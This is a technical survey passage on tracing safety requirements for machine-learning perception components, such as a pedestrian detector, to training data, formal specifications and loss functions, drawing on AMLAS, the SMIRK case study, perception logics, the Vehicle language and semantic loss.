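Better tools can reduce the number of steps that a team has to trust. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes a compiler for a specialized chip. The compiler saves the result of each transformation, so an engineer can follow the weights from the network's layers to the binary files. In simulation, a small digit-recognition network gave bit-accurate results, although the team still had to connect the layers by hand. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends one of the generators that Valot's team had used, so that it can produce predictable code for several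 processor cores at once.

In *TorchLean* (2026), engineers define the network in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and use the same definition to run the network and to prove properties of it. The proofs do not cover the fast routines that do the arithmetic.

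## Tracing requirements to training data

A person can check a link from R1 to a training image by judging whether the image shows a pedestrian in the dark. But R1 is a single sentence and a training dataset may contain 100,000 images, and a link from R1 to the whole dataset doesn't justify including any particular image. Engineers therefore connect R1 to the images through data requirements, which state what the dataset must contain, and through a breakdown of the operating conditions into parts that they can link to individual images.

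### From a safety requirement to an image

At the University of York, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process with six stages, each of which produces part of a safety case. The first three stages lead from the safety of the whole system to the data. For the braking function, the chain might look like this:

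- System safety requirement: the car shall brake for a pedestrian in its path.
- Requirement on the component that contains the network: R1.
- Machine learning requirement, about something measurable in the network's output: the network shall find at least 93% of pedestrians in single images, whatever their pose.
- Data requirement: the training images shall include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 50 meters, by day and by night.
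- Data item: image 48213, with the tags "night", "40 m" and "walking".

The 93% comes from an example in AMLAS. In a real project, the figure should come from the safety analysis. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) addresses that step. Its example is a network that detects "No Entry" signs from a taxiing aircraft so that the system can warn the pilot. The safety assessment allows at most 4 failures from missed signs in 10,000 flights. With an average of two signs per flight, the chance of missing any one sign may be at most 2 in 10,000. But the system uses 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in enough of them. If six detections were enough and the errors in the 12 images were independent, the network could miss the sign in about 12% of single images and still meet the target. The real allowance would be smaller, because consecutive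 images look alike and a network that misses a sign in one image will probably miss it in the next.

Hawkins and colleagues divide data requirements into four kinds:

- Relevance: the data must match the conditions of use. For a car, that excludes aerial views of the road.
- Completeness: the data must cover the whole range of conditions, such as every time of day and kind of street lighting.
- Accuracy: the labels must be right. In one study they cite, a model for reading retinal scans made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled disputed labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.
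- Balance: the data must have a suitable distribution. DeepMind trained a model to predict kidney failure on records that were 93.6% male, although doctors would use it for women too.

The team must also justify in writing why these requirements are enough, and log how it collected the data. It divides the data into a development set, an internal test set and a verification set that the developers never see. Some teams use a standard form to link each data requirement to the system-level goal behind it. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) describes a template in which the engineer names that goal in a "vertical traceability" field.

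### Dividing up the operating conditions

Completeness is the hardest of the four to trace, because someone must first define the full range of conditions. Aravantinos and Diehl designed their domain coverage model for this purpose. If a function must recognize obstacles "in urban context", the model divides "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image links to a part of the model, and each part links to the requirement. Writing the model can also expose ambiguities. Aravantinos and Diehl ask, for example, whether a highway inside the city limits counts as urban. R1 has a similar ambiguity, since "by day and by night" doesn't mention dusk.

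They offer a rule of thumb for the level of detail. If too many images link to one part of the model, that part is too coarse, and the link doesn't justify any particular image. A part with too few images is too fine, and the team will never fill the whole model with images at that level of detail. They don't say how many is too many. They also accept that a team may have to adjust the model after seeing the data, which is odd for a requirement but probably unavoidable.

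A breakdown for R1 could use six conditions:

| Condition | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | daylight, dusk, lit street at night, unlit road at night | 4 |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Distance | bands of 8 meters, from 10 to 50 meters | 5 |
| Pose | standing, walking, running, crouching, bending over, pushing a stroller | 6 |
| Occlusion | fully visible, partly hidden, mostly hidden | 3 |
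| Background | city street, residential street, country road, parking lot | 4 |

This gives 4 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 5,760 cells, so a dataset of 100,000 images has an average of about 17 images per cell. If the images fell evenly across the cells, almost no cells would be empty.

Real images aren't spread evenly across conditions. Suppose that 5% of the images show unlit roads, 1% snow, 20% the farthest distance band, 2% crouching people, 10% people who are mostly hidden, and 25% country roads. If these conditions are independent, the team would have to collect 20 million images to expect one with all six. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example, in which 43 types of road sign in various weathers, times of day and degrees of occlusion make 16,856 combinations. They concede that most practical systems can't cover everything, and ask the team to identify the gaps and explain why they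 are harmless. They also want the verification set to concentrate on difficult combinations, which are rare in ordinary driving.

The breakdown can be traced in both directions, like a trace matrix for code. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage metrics by De Gelder and colleagues. The first measures how much of the operating conditions the recorded driving covers, so a low value indicates holes, or conditions missing from the recordings. The second measures how much of the recorded driving fits the list of scenario types, so a low value indicates orphans, or recorded situations that match no type on the list.

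A team can get fuller cells by merging some of them. Without pose and background, R1 has only 240 cells, with an average of 417 images each. But the crouching pedestrians have now disappeared from the trace, and nobody would notice if the dataset contained none. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) recommends merging parameters where possible but warns about this danger. It suggests splitting the merged ranges again temporarily to see whether any new safety-critical behavior appears. (ODD stands for operational design domain, the usual term for the conditions in which a system is meant to work.)

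Pairwise coverage also reduces the amount of data needed. It requires every value of each condition to appear with every value of every other condition, but larger combinations may be missing. R1 then needs 279 pairs instead of 5,760 cells, and each image covers 15 pairs. At least 30 images are needed, because six poses and five distance bands make 30 pairs and each image covers only one of those.

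Pairwise coverage requires far fewer images than covering every combination, but it can miss combinations of three or more conditions. The dataset could contain a crouching pedestrian at night, a crouching pedestrian in snow and a snowy night, but no crouching pedestrian on a snowy night. One image per pair is also far too little for training, since a network usually needs many examples of a condition. Pairwise coverage therefore seems better suited to choosing test scenarios than to specifying training data.

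### SMIRK, a complete worked case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all of AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system and published the code, data and safety case. The system, SMIRK, runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million weights checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. The team kept the operating conditions as easy as possible: a rural road in clear daylight, a maximum speed of 70 kilometers per hour, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

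#### Requirements and data

SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team turned the "if" into a requirement to identify pedestrians and the "only if" into a requirement to reject false alarms. It then wrote six quantitative performance requirements and four robustness requirements about operating conditions, pose, size and appearance.

From these, the team derived 20 data requirements, in AMLAS's four categories. For example, the data must include pedestrians at 10 to 100 meters and partial views of people crossing the road, and no bounding box may be more than 10% too large. The team linked the two sets of requirements in a matrix. The requirement to identify pedestrians is marked in 18 of the 19 columns, which barely narrows down the data requirements relevant to it. The matrix has no column for the twentieth data requirement, that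 the dataset contain both positive and negative examples. Borg and colleagues say they included that one mainly to match earlier work and to preempt questions from safety assessors.

The team then used scripts to generate the images, running each of the simulator's eight suitable pedestrian models through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios contained spheres, cones and other simple shapes that shouldn't trigger braking. Simulated data is easy to trace because every condition is a setting in a script and the simulator supplies the pedestrian's exact outline. The team assigned each pedestrian model to only one of the three datasets. It trained the detector on models of two men and one woman, and kept the only child model for verification.

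#### Test results

Engineers who hadn't developed the network tested it on 208,884 verification images. With the anomaly detector switched on, the main results were as follows:

| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.015% |
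| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 2.3% |

Without the anomaly detector, false positives were 0.21%, over the limit. The detector brought them within the limit but also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 meters rose from 165 to 2,927.

The sequence requirement resembles R4, the requirement not to lose a pedestrian for more than three frames. As written, it requires that in 99% of five-image sequences, the system miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. The published results allow 3% of sequences to exceed that limit instead of 1%, so the system's rate of 2.3% passes the test but fails the requirement. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. A trace link between the requirement and its test would be the same with either limit.

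To test the complete system, the team reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios and reported that these cover every pair of conditions. However, 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair, because six pedestrian models and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. In the published list, a pedestrian moves straight toward the car in only one scenario. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. One of the two collisions was with the pedestrian running toward the car, and the car had hardly slowed down before impact.

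#### Gaps the team reported

Borg and colleagues report several limits of the project. Almost nothing in the simulated scenery varied except the clouds, so the negative examples were poor. They call it an open question how to write data requirements for negative examples from a simulator. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects within 10 meters. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature. Industry partners worried about liability, and the project removed most records of which partner had contributed what.

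The SMIRK study's main finding about effort is that even this very simple braking system needed a large safety case, with 34 kinds of artifact. A system for real streets would need many more data requirements, and its developers could not use the scripts that made SMIRK's images so easy to tag.

### Where the list of conditions comes from

SMIRK's team could take the list of possible pedestrians from the simulator's catalog. For a real system, someone has to decide which parameters matter, and in 2026 the German Aerospace Center published two opposite methods for deciding this.

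*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which engineers first describe how people will use the system, list its operating conditions in a table, and assign its functions to components. They then derive a separate table for each component that contains a network, and trace that table's parameters to the system's table, as the European regulator also asks in its guidance. The component's table adds two columns, one for each parameter's expected distribution and one for the sensor that measures it.

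Werner and colleagues use the example of PYCASX, which warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. The system's table allows altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft matters for the network that advises pilots to climb or descend. The researchers therefore replaced altitude with relative altitude, and calculated its largest value from the maximum vertical speed and the time until the aircraft are closest.

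The same step would convert the distances in R1 into sizes in the image. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 meters tall is 170 pixels tall at 10 meters and 34 pixels tall at 50 meters. The five distance bands are equally wide on the road, but the nearest covers heights from 170 down to 94 pixels and the farthest only from 40 to 34. A team that plans its dataset in meters might therefore have very few images per pixel of height at close range, where the pedestrian's size in the image changes fastest.

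Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from data that a team has already collected. They argue that experts often can't list the conditions of a complex system in advance, especially how the parameters depend on one another. In their method, each recorded situation *i* becomes the center of a bell-shaped region. A new situation *x* gets a score *α*ᵢ(*x*) between 0 and 1, which falls as *x* moves away from the center. The scores combine as

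*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) … (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*))

and *x* belongs to the operating conditions if *α*(*x*) reaches a threshold. Two recorded situations with scores of 0.5 each give 0.75, for example. If a situation that engineers have marked as outside the conditions scores too high, the method shrinks the regions responsible.

This describes precisely where the data lies, which would be useful for a monitor that warns when the car leaves familiar conditions. It is a poor starting point for traceability, because conditions derived from the data can't show which data is missing. If nobody photographed a crouching pedestrian in snow, that situation falls outside the derived conditions, although R1 still covers it. The team would need a separately written list of conditions to compare with the derived ones.

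Once a list exists, the team has to check the dataset against it. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) proposes checking whether the data has the expected distribution before checking whether it covers the necessary combinations, because adding data to correct the distribution also changes the mix of combinations. The two goals can conflict. For example, adding ten images to each of R1's snowy cells would make snow much more common in the dataset than on most roads.

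### Data that was present but not learned

A link from R1 to an image records that the image was in the dataset, but it doesn't establish that the network learned to handle what the image shows. Hawkins and colleagues write that data alone can't guarantee that a network will meet its safety requirements.

In SMIRK, for example, one data requirement calls for partial views of pedestrians. The scripts produced them, so a complete trace matrix would have marked partial views as covered. Yet in the verification images where the pedestrian touched the edge of the frame, the detector missed 165 of 1,031 people, or 16%. With the anomaly detector, the figure was 22%. These images made up only 0.5% of the set, so the problem did not show in the overall results. The detector also missed exactly 165 people within 50 meters, so nearly all of its close misses were probably people entering or leaving the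 picture.

SMIRK's results for children show the opposite case. The training images contained no children, but the system still detected the child in 99.4% of the images showing one within 80 meters. A trace from "all types of pedestrians" to the training set would have revealed this gap, which turned out to be harmless, at least in the simulator. So having relevant training data was not enough for good performance, and in this case it was not necessary either.

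Data traceability is still defensible. AMLAS never treats the data as sufficient, and it has separate stages for testing the network. The tags that link images to requirements also let the team divide its test results into slices, as Borg and colleagues did, and trace poor results on a slice to a data requirement. This link is useful because engineers can change the data, unlike a file of weights. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that fails more often in bright sunlight, after which the team collects more sunlit images. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) build a process on this idea, in which engineers use failures to revise the requirements for the data, the model and the system together.

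The team cannot be sure the change will work until it has retrained and tested the network. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) notes that the usual records of where data came from show little about how individual examples shape training. Estimating that influence requires separate methods.

The defense also depends on someone having thought of the right slice. All of R1's 5,760 cells contain a pedestrian, because R1 is about detecting pedestrians. A team could fill them all and still train a network that reports a pedestrian in every image, and that network would satisfy R1. R1 doesn't require images of empty roads, which the toy daylight detector also lacked. The braking function needs a further requirement about false alarms, like the "only if" in SMIRK, for a trace to reveal that these images are missing.

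## Writing requirements for perception precisely enough to trace

Data requirements specify which images belong in a dataset, but not what the network must do with a new image. R1 doesn't formally specify that either, because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. A color image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is a list of about 6.2 million numbers, and no single number means "person", because the same value could come from a coat, a wet road or a hedge.

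Developers still need good requirements. According to *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins, 2025), they have to write safety requirements in a form that supports machine learning and be able to show that those requirements are sufficient and valid.

Researchers have tried to work around the missing definition by writing requirements about the detector's outputs over time, human performance on the same images, measurements with physical units, or concepts such as "wheels", instead of about pixels.

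### Logics over a detector's outputs

In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) points out that several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software did not classify the object consistently, so the car couldn't predict its path. The usual metrics for image classifiers miss such inconsistencies because they score each frame separately.

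A perception logic takes as input a list of the objects detected in each frame, with their classes, confidence scores, bounding boxes and identity numbers. Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues suggest one such logic, Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*. It lets an engineer refer to all objects in a frame, store the time of that frame, and compare it with later ones. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, adds geometry. TQTL can express that an object keeps its class, but STPL is needed to express that the object doesn't "teleport" across the picture between two frames.

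R4, the requirement not to lose a detected pedestrian for more than three consecutive frames, looks like this in STPL:

```
□ ∀a@x. ( C(a) = pedestrian ∧ P(a) ≥ 0.5  →
    ◇ ( 1 ≤ F − x ≤ 4  ∧
        ∃b. ( b = a ∧ C(b) = pedestrian ∧ P(b) ≥ 0.5 ) ) )
```

The square means "in every frame" and the diamond "in this or some later frame". *C* is an object's class, *P* is its confidence, *F* is the current frame number and *x* is the stored one. The formula means that whenever the function detects a pedestrian with a confidence of at least 0.5, it must detect the same pedestrian again one to four frames later.

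Suppose a pedestrian stays in view for ten frames, with these invented scores:

| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Detected | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Margin | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.27 | – | – | – | – |

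The function loses the pedestrian in frames 2 to 4 and detects them again in frame 5, so the result is "true". The check skips frames 6 to 9 as starting points because fewer than four frames follow each of them. If the formula were applied literally, it would fail at the end of every recording.

STPL's semantics give only true or false. In a related logic for continuous signals, which *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026) describes, a basic statement is true when the value of some function is at least zero, and that value can serve as a margin. The same idea works here with the confidence minus 0.5. The usual rule is to take the smallest margin wherever the formula requires all of several conditions, and the largest wherever one is enough. With *p*ₓ as the confidence in frame *x*, the margin for R4 is

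min over *x* of max( 0.5 − *p*ₓ, *p*ₓ₊₁ − 0.5, *p*ₓ₊₂ − 0.5, *p*ₓ₊₃ − 0.5, *p*ₓ₊₄ − 0.5 )

The smallest value in the table is 0.08, at frame 1, so the result stays "true" as long as each score changes by less than 0.08. If the score in frame 5 dropped to 0.47, the gap would last four frames, and the requirement would fail with a margin of −0.03. To compute the margin, the team has to log the low-confidence detections that a detector would normally discard.

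#### What the formula leaves open

Writing the formula also reveals gaps in R4's English wording. A pedestrian who walks out of the image or passes behind a parked van counts as lost. The team could exempt people whose last bounding box touches the edge of the image, but SMIRK's detector did poorly on those people, and the exemption would hide that weakness.

Checking the formula requires only the detector's output and reliable identity numbers, not ground truth. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that a tracking algorithm supplies the numbers, but they assigned them by hand in their case study. The check reports a loss that didn't happen if the tracker gives a pedestrian a new number after a gap, and misses a real loss if the tracker gives the old number to someone else. A detector that never reports anything satisfies R4. Only R1 rules out such a detector, and checking R1 requires labeled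 images.

R4 is also too strict as an absolute rule. Pai settles on a limit of 10% missed images for the taxiway sign detector. If a pedestrian detector running at 30 frames a second missed 10% of frames independently, it would miss four or more in a row about once every six minutes that a pedestrian is in view. A team would therefore have to add a permitted failure rate, as SMIRK's developers did.

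R4 can then link to the formula, and the formula to the result for each recorded drive, but neither link leads into the network. Hekmatnejad and colleagues provide an open-source tool that checks recordings, and R4's formula belongs to a class that such tools can check in polynomial time. *PerceMon* (2021) describes a monitor that runs while the system operates.

#### Letting a language model write the formula

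Few engineers write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate requirements into it. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tests Req2LTL, a method built on GPT-4o, on three academic benchmarks. Its formulas matched the reference exactly in 95.3%, 94.5% and 96.7% of cases. An older tool, NL2TL, did about as well, and two others reached around 90%.

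These figures come from short, regular formulas with abstract placeholders, and newer models may well do better. But the formulas are in linear temporal logic, which has the square and the diamond but no way to refer to objects in a frame, so these benchmarks don't measure everything R4 would need. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses messier material, 15 requirements from a public dataset that someone first formalized by hand. The models also explain each formula in plain language, which a reviewer can compare with the original requirement.

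Reviewers can miss a wrong translation. If a model wrote 3 instead of 4 in R4's formula, most reviewers would probably accept it, since R4 mentions three frames. Running the formula on the ten frames above would expose the mistake, because the three-frame gap, which R4 permits, would fail.

### Human performance as the standard

People can recognize a pedestrian even though they can't define one in pixels. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases its requirements on this ability, so a change to an image that doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect the network's.

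They start from an existing checklist of 1,470 hazards in computer vision and keep the 954 that a change to a single image could represent. They choose eight distortions available in standard software, including frost, blur and changes in brightness, each for a different entry on the checklist. They then measure how much a distortion changes an image for a human viewer, which they call Δᵥ. It is 0 if people can't see the change or if the change improves the image. Otherwise, it is 1 minus a standard score for how much of the original's visual information survives.

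About 2,000 people recruited online then looked at images for 200 milliseconds each and chose "car" or "not car". For each distortion, the experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and distorted images and collected five answers per image, which makes 80,000 answers in all. The researchers looked for the value of Δᵥ at which human performance drops significantly. For frost, this gives two requirements:

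- Correctness-preservation: up to a Δᵥ of 0.84, the network shall be at least as accurate on frosted images as on the originals.
- Prediction-preservation: up to a Δᵥ of 0.91, the network shall keep its answers as consistently as it does when the change is barely visible.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this overstates how poorly they performed. ResNet50, a widely used network, was right on 99.5% of the original images and 99.1% of those with added noise, a loss of 0.45 percentage points. A network passed only if its loss plus 1.645 standard deviations was zero or less. ResNet50's standard deviation was 0.61 points, so it needed to score a full point higher on noisy images than on the originals, but it had only half a point left to gain. Testing more batches wouldn't help, because the standard deviation measures how much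 results vary between batches of 50 images, and adding batches doesn't reduce that variation. Some failures did reflect a substantial loss of accuracy. On a dataset of very small images, one network's accuracy fell by 8 points when the contrast changed.

The ground truth takes a lot of work to obtain because each limit applies only to one task, one kind of image and one distortion. For frost, the correctness limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on the very small images. A pedestrian version would need a new experiment with road scenes. Correctness-preservation also needs labeled images, whereas prediction-preservation compares the network only with itself.

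The method gives an unusually complete traceability chain, from a hazard on the checklist to a distortion, to a measured limit, to program-generated test images. But it can't replace R1, because a network that misses a third of pedestrians in clear images may also miss a third of them in frost and still pass. The requirement also averages over the whole range of Δᵥ, so good results in light frost can hide bad ones in heavy frost.

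### Measurements, vectors and the embedding gap

Engineers can write exact requirements for networks that take a few measurements instead of an image. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, describe a car driving in a crosswind on a straight road 6 meters wide. A small network receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The system requirement is that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 meters.

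Daggitt and colleagues prove that any controller *c* will do if, for all readings *x* (current) and *y* (previous) between −3.25 and 3.25 meters,

|*c*(*x*, *y*) + 2*x* − *y*| < 1.25

This is a requirement on the network in physical units. The network never receives meters, however. Other code first scales the positions from the range −4 to 4 meters to the range 0 to 1, and tools that verify networks work with the scaled numbers. VNN-LIB, a common file format for such tools, refers to inputs and outputs only by number. Without its declarations, a VNN-LIB file for one half of the condition would look roughly like this:

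```
(assert (>= X_0 0.09375))
(assert (<= X_0 0.90625))
(assert (>= X_1 0.09375))
(assert (<= X_1 0.90625))
(assert (>= (- (+ Y_0 (* 16.0 X_0)) (* 8.0 X_1)) 5.25))
```

The file describes a violation, and the requirement holds if the tool can prove that no input produces one. A road safety expert could review the version in meters but not this one. If a colleague later changed the scaling to −5 to 5 meters and forgot to update the file, 0.90625 would mean 4.06 meters instead of 3.25, and the tool would still accept the file. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two versions.

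Their language, Vehicle, is meant to close it. The engineer writes the requirement once, in meters, along with the scaling function, and the compiler works out the numbers for the verification tool. From the same text it can produce a loss function for training and a statement for Agda, a program in which people write computer-checked proofs. The result is a chain with three links:

- Any controller that meets the condition in meters keeps the car on the road.
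- Any network that meets the condition on scaled numbers also meets the one in meters.
- This particular network meets the condition on scaled numbers.

Each link is backed by a proof or an automated check, which is much stronger evidence than a comment above a function. The last link points to a particular file of weights, and Vehicle stores a fingerprint of that file, so the old proof no longer passes if someone retrains the network. Some things must still be taken on trust, since Agda accepts the verification tool's answer without rechecking it, and the method treats the network's arithmetic as exact.

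This approach needs no labeled data, but the model of wind and sensor errors has to be right. R2 would suit this approach if a small network computed the brake demand from distance and closing speed. The requirement is that brake(*d*, *v*) ≤ brake(*d*, *v*′) for every distance *d* and any two speeds *v* ≤ *v*′.

R1 doesn't suit Vehicle, which Daggitt and colleagues accept isn't easily applicable to computer vision. For image networks, the properties that verification tools can handle mostly concern small changes to pixels. For example, a team could require that no change of up to 1% in any pixel of image 48213 alters the network's answer. Such a requirement can link to one labeled image, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian in any other scene.

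### Requirements about concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, try to write exact requirements for image networks by replacing pixels with named concepts. An example in their language, Con_spec, is

predict(truck) → wheels > ears

If the network answers "truck", the concept "wheels" must be more strongly present in the image than "ears". This requirement is meant to check that the network gives its answer for the right reasons.

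The researchers measure how strongly a concept is present using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image or a caption into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and similar content gets embeddings that point in similar directions. The direction for "metallic" is the average of the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". Including all of CLIP in a proof would be too slow, so the researchers fit a linear map from the tested network's internal embedding to CLIP's.

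A test of this approach on ResNet18, a network that sorted images into ten classes, used 18 concepts and 522 comparisons. For trucks, the comparisons held on most test images, except for comparisons involving the concept "text". Proofs were harder because the properties held only in small regions of the embedding space, although a solver needed only seconds for each proof. For trucks and for cars, the region where every comparison held contained a single point.

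The linear map also limits which errors the method can catch. ResNet18 misclassified one plane as a ship. CLIP classified the plane correctly from the image, but classified it as a ship when given ResNet18's embedding through the map. Similarly, if a network misses a pedestrian, CLIP would probably not detect a person from the mapped embedding either. A requirement such as "if the image contains a person, report a pedestrian" would then be satisfied even though the network failed. So Con_spec seems better suited to checking the reasons for a detection than to finding missed pedestrians.

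Nobody has to label concepts in individual images, but an expert has to supply the comparisons, and those can be wrong. For example, requiring "legs > wheels" for pedestrians fails for people in wheelchairs, even though it seems sensible.

Con_spec can be traced to some of the weights. Mangal and colleagues prove that they need to check only the part of the network after the embedding, which in ResNet18 is a single layer with 5,120 weights. But the proof uses that layer as a whole, so it doesn't show which weight serves which concept. Designers can link requirements to more specific parts of the network by building named concepts into it.

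A newer approach replaces the words with example pictures. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (2025) notes that most perception logics depend on a detector's labels, so engineers can't specify anything the detector has no label for. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), a basic condition depends on whether the embedding of the current camera image is within a threshold distance of the embeddings of some target images. A team could specify "child at the curb" with twenty photographs, and a reviewer could look at all of them. The threshold is harder to review because distance between embeddings has no physical unit.

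## Turning requirements into loss terms and training constraints

The rule that no object is both pedestrian and vehicle (R3) is easy to write as a formula. But training changes the weights only through the loss function, so the formula has no effect until someone adds a term for it. That term has to fall smoothly as the network's outputs come closer to obeying the rule. A count of violations won't work because a tiny change in one weight almost never changes the count, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

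### R3 as a penalty

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derive such a term from probability. They treat each output as the probability that a label is true, and treat the labels as independent. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that labels drawn at random from these outputs obey the rule. Up to a constant factor,

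loss = −ln Σₓ ( ∏ *p*ᵢ · ∏ (1 − *p*ⱼ) )

where the sum runs over every combination *x* of labels that the rule allows, *i* runs over the labels that are true in *x*, and *j* over those that are false.

Suppose the network gives an object a pedestrian score of 0.6 and a vehicle score of 0.5. R3 allows three of the four combinations:

- pedestrian only: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- vehicle only: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
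- neither: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

The chance that the rule holds is 0.70, so the loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36. Lowering the vehicle score to 0.1 would cut the loss to 0.06, while lowering the pedestrian score to 0.1 would cut it to 0.05. If the object is a person, the network can therefore satisfy R3 by missing the pedestrian, which breaks R1.

The labels usually prevent this. Training minimizes the existing loss plus *λ* times the semantic loss, where engineers choose the number *λ*. For an object labeled as a pedestrian, the existing loss typically contains −ln *p*, where *p* is the pedestrian score. When *p* is 0.6, the gradient with respect to *p* is −1.67 for that term and +0.71 for the R3 term. Training therefore raises the pedestrian score if *λ* is below about 2.3, but with a larger *λ* the score falls at first, despite the label. Both losses lower the vehicle score, and the conflict fades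 as that score approaches zero.

On an unlabeled image, nothing offsets the R3 term in this way, so it lowers both scores. Xu and colleagues used a stricter rule, that exactly one label is true, on unlabeled images. With only 100 labeled handwritten digits, this rule raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. However, every image in that dataset contains a digit. A pedestrian detector also needs a "neither" label, which it could predict whenever an image is hard to classify.

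### Satisfying a rule by avoiding it

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, produced an extreme case of this problem. They trained networks to read handwritten digits but removed the labels from every 6. The only information about 6s came from a rule that an image is a 6 if it reads as a 9 when turned upside down. The network trained with semantic loss never read an upside-down 6 as a 9, so it always satisfied the rule, but it also recognized none of the 6s. Its overall accuracy was 76.1%, against 88.4% for a network trained without the rule.

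Takemura and Inoue's own method ties each rule more directly to individual outputs. It recognized 92% of the 6s, but only 42% on a second set of digits, and 66% when the hidden digit was 9. *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) proves that a common class of logic losses has this bias toward making a rule's premise false.

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) avoids this problem by blocking the gradient to the premise, so that the rule can change only the conclusion. A team could write R3 as "if pedestrian, then not vehicle" and block the gradient to the pedestrian score, so that the R3 term could lower only the vehicle score. The term would also lower the vehicle score for real vehicles that the network partly mistakes for people, so the change protects R1 but worsens vehicle detection. However, a reviewer could find that choice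 in the training code and question it.

The team should also report how often the rule was tested, which happens only when its premise holds. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) reports the share of such cases and the satisfaction score for those cases alone. A detector that never reports a pedestrian would then have a share of zero and no satisfaction score, instead of a perfect one.

### DL2 and fuzzy logics

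Semantic loss handles a rule as a whole, which can require a sum over millions of combinations. Other methods, known as differentiable logics, translate each "and", "or" and "implies" into arithmetic separately. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) describes the main ones. DL2 ("Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics") builds its losses from comparisons, turning *x* ≤ *y* into the loss max(*x* − *y*, 0). Fuzzy logics give every statement a degree of truth from 0 to 1, and the loss is 1 minus that degree.

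In this table, *a* and *b* are losses for DL2 and degrees of truth for the fuzzy logics. The last column uses the same scores as before, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Method | A and B | A or B | If A, then B | Loss for R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | *a* + *b* | *ab* | "not A, or B" | 0.02 |
| Gödel | min(*a*, *b*) | max(*a*, *b*) | 1 if *a* ≤ *b*, otherwise *b* | 0.50 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | min(1, *a* + *b*) | min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*) | 0.10 |
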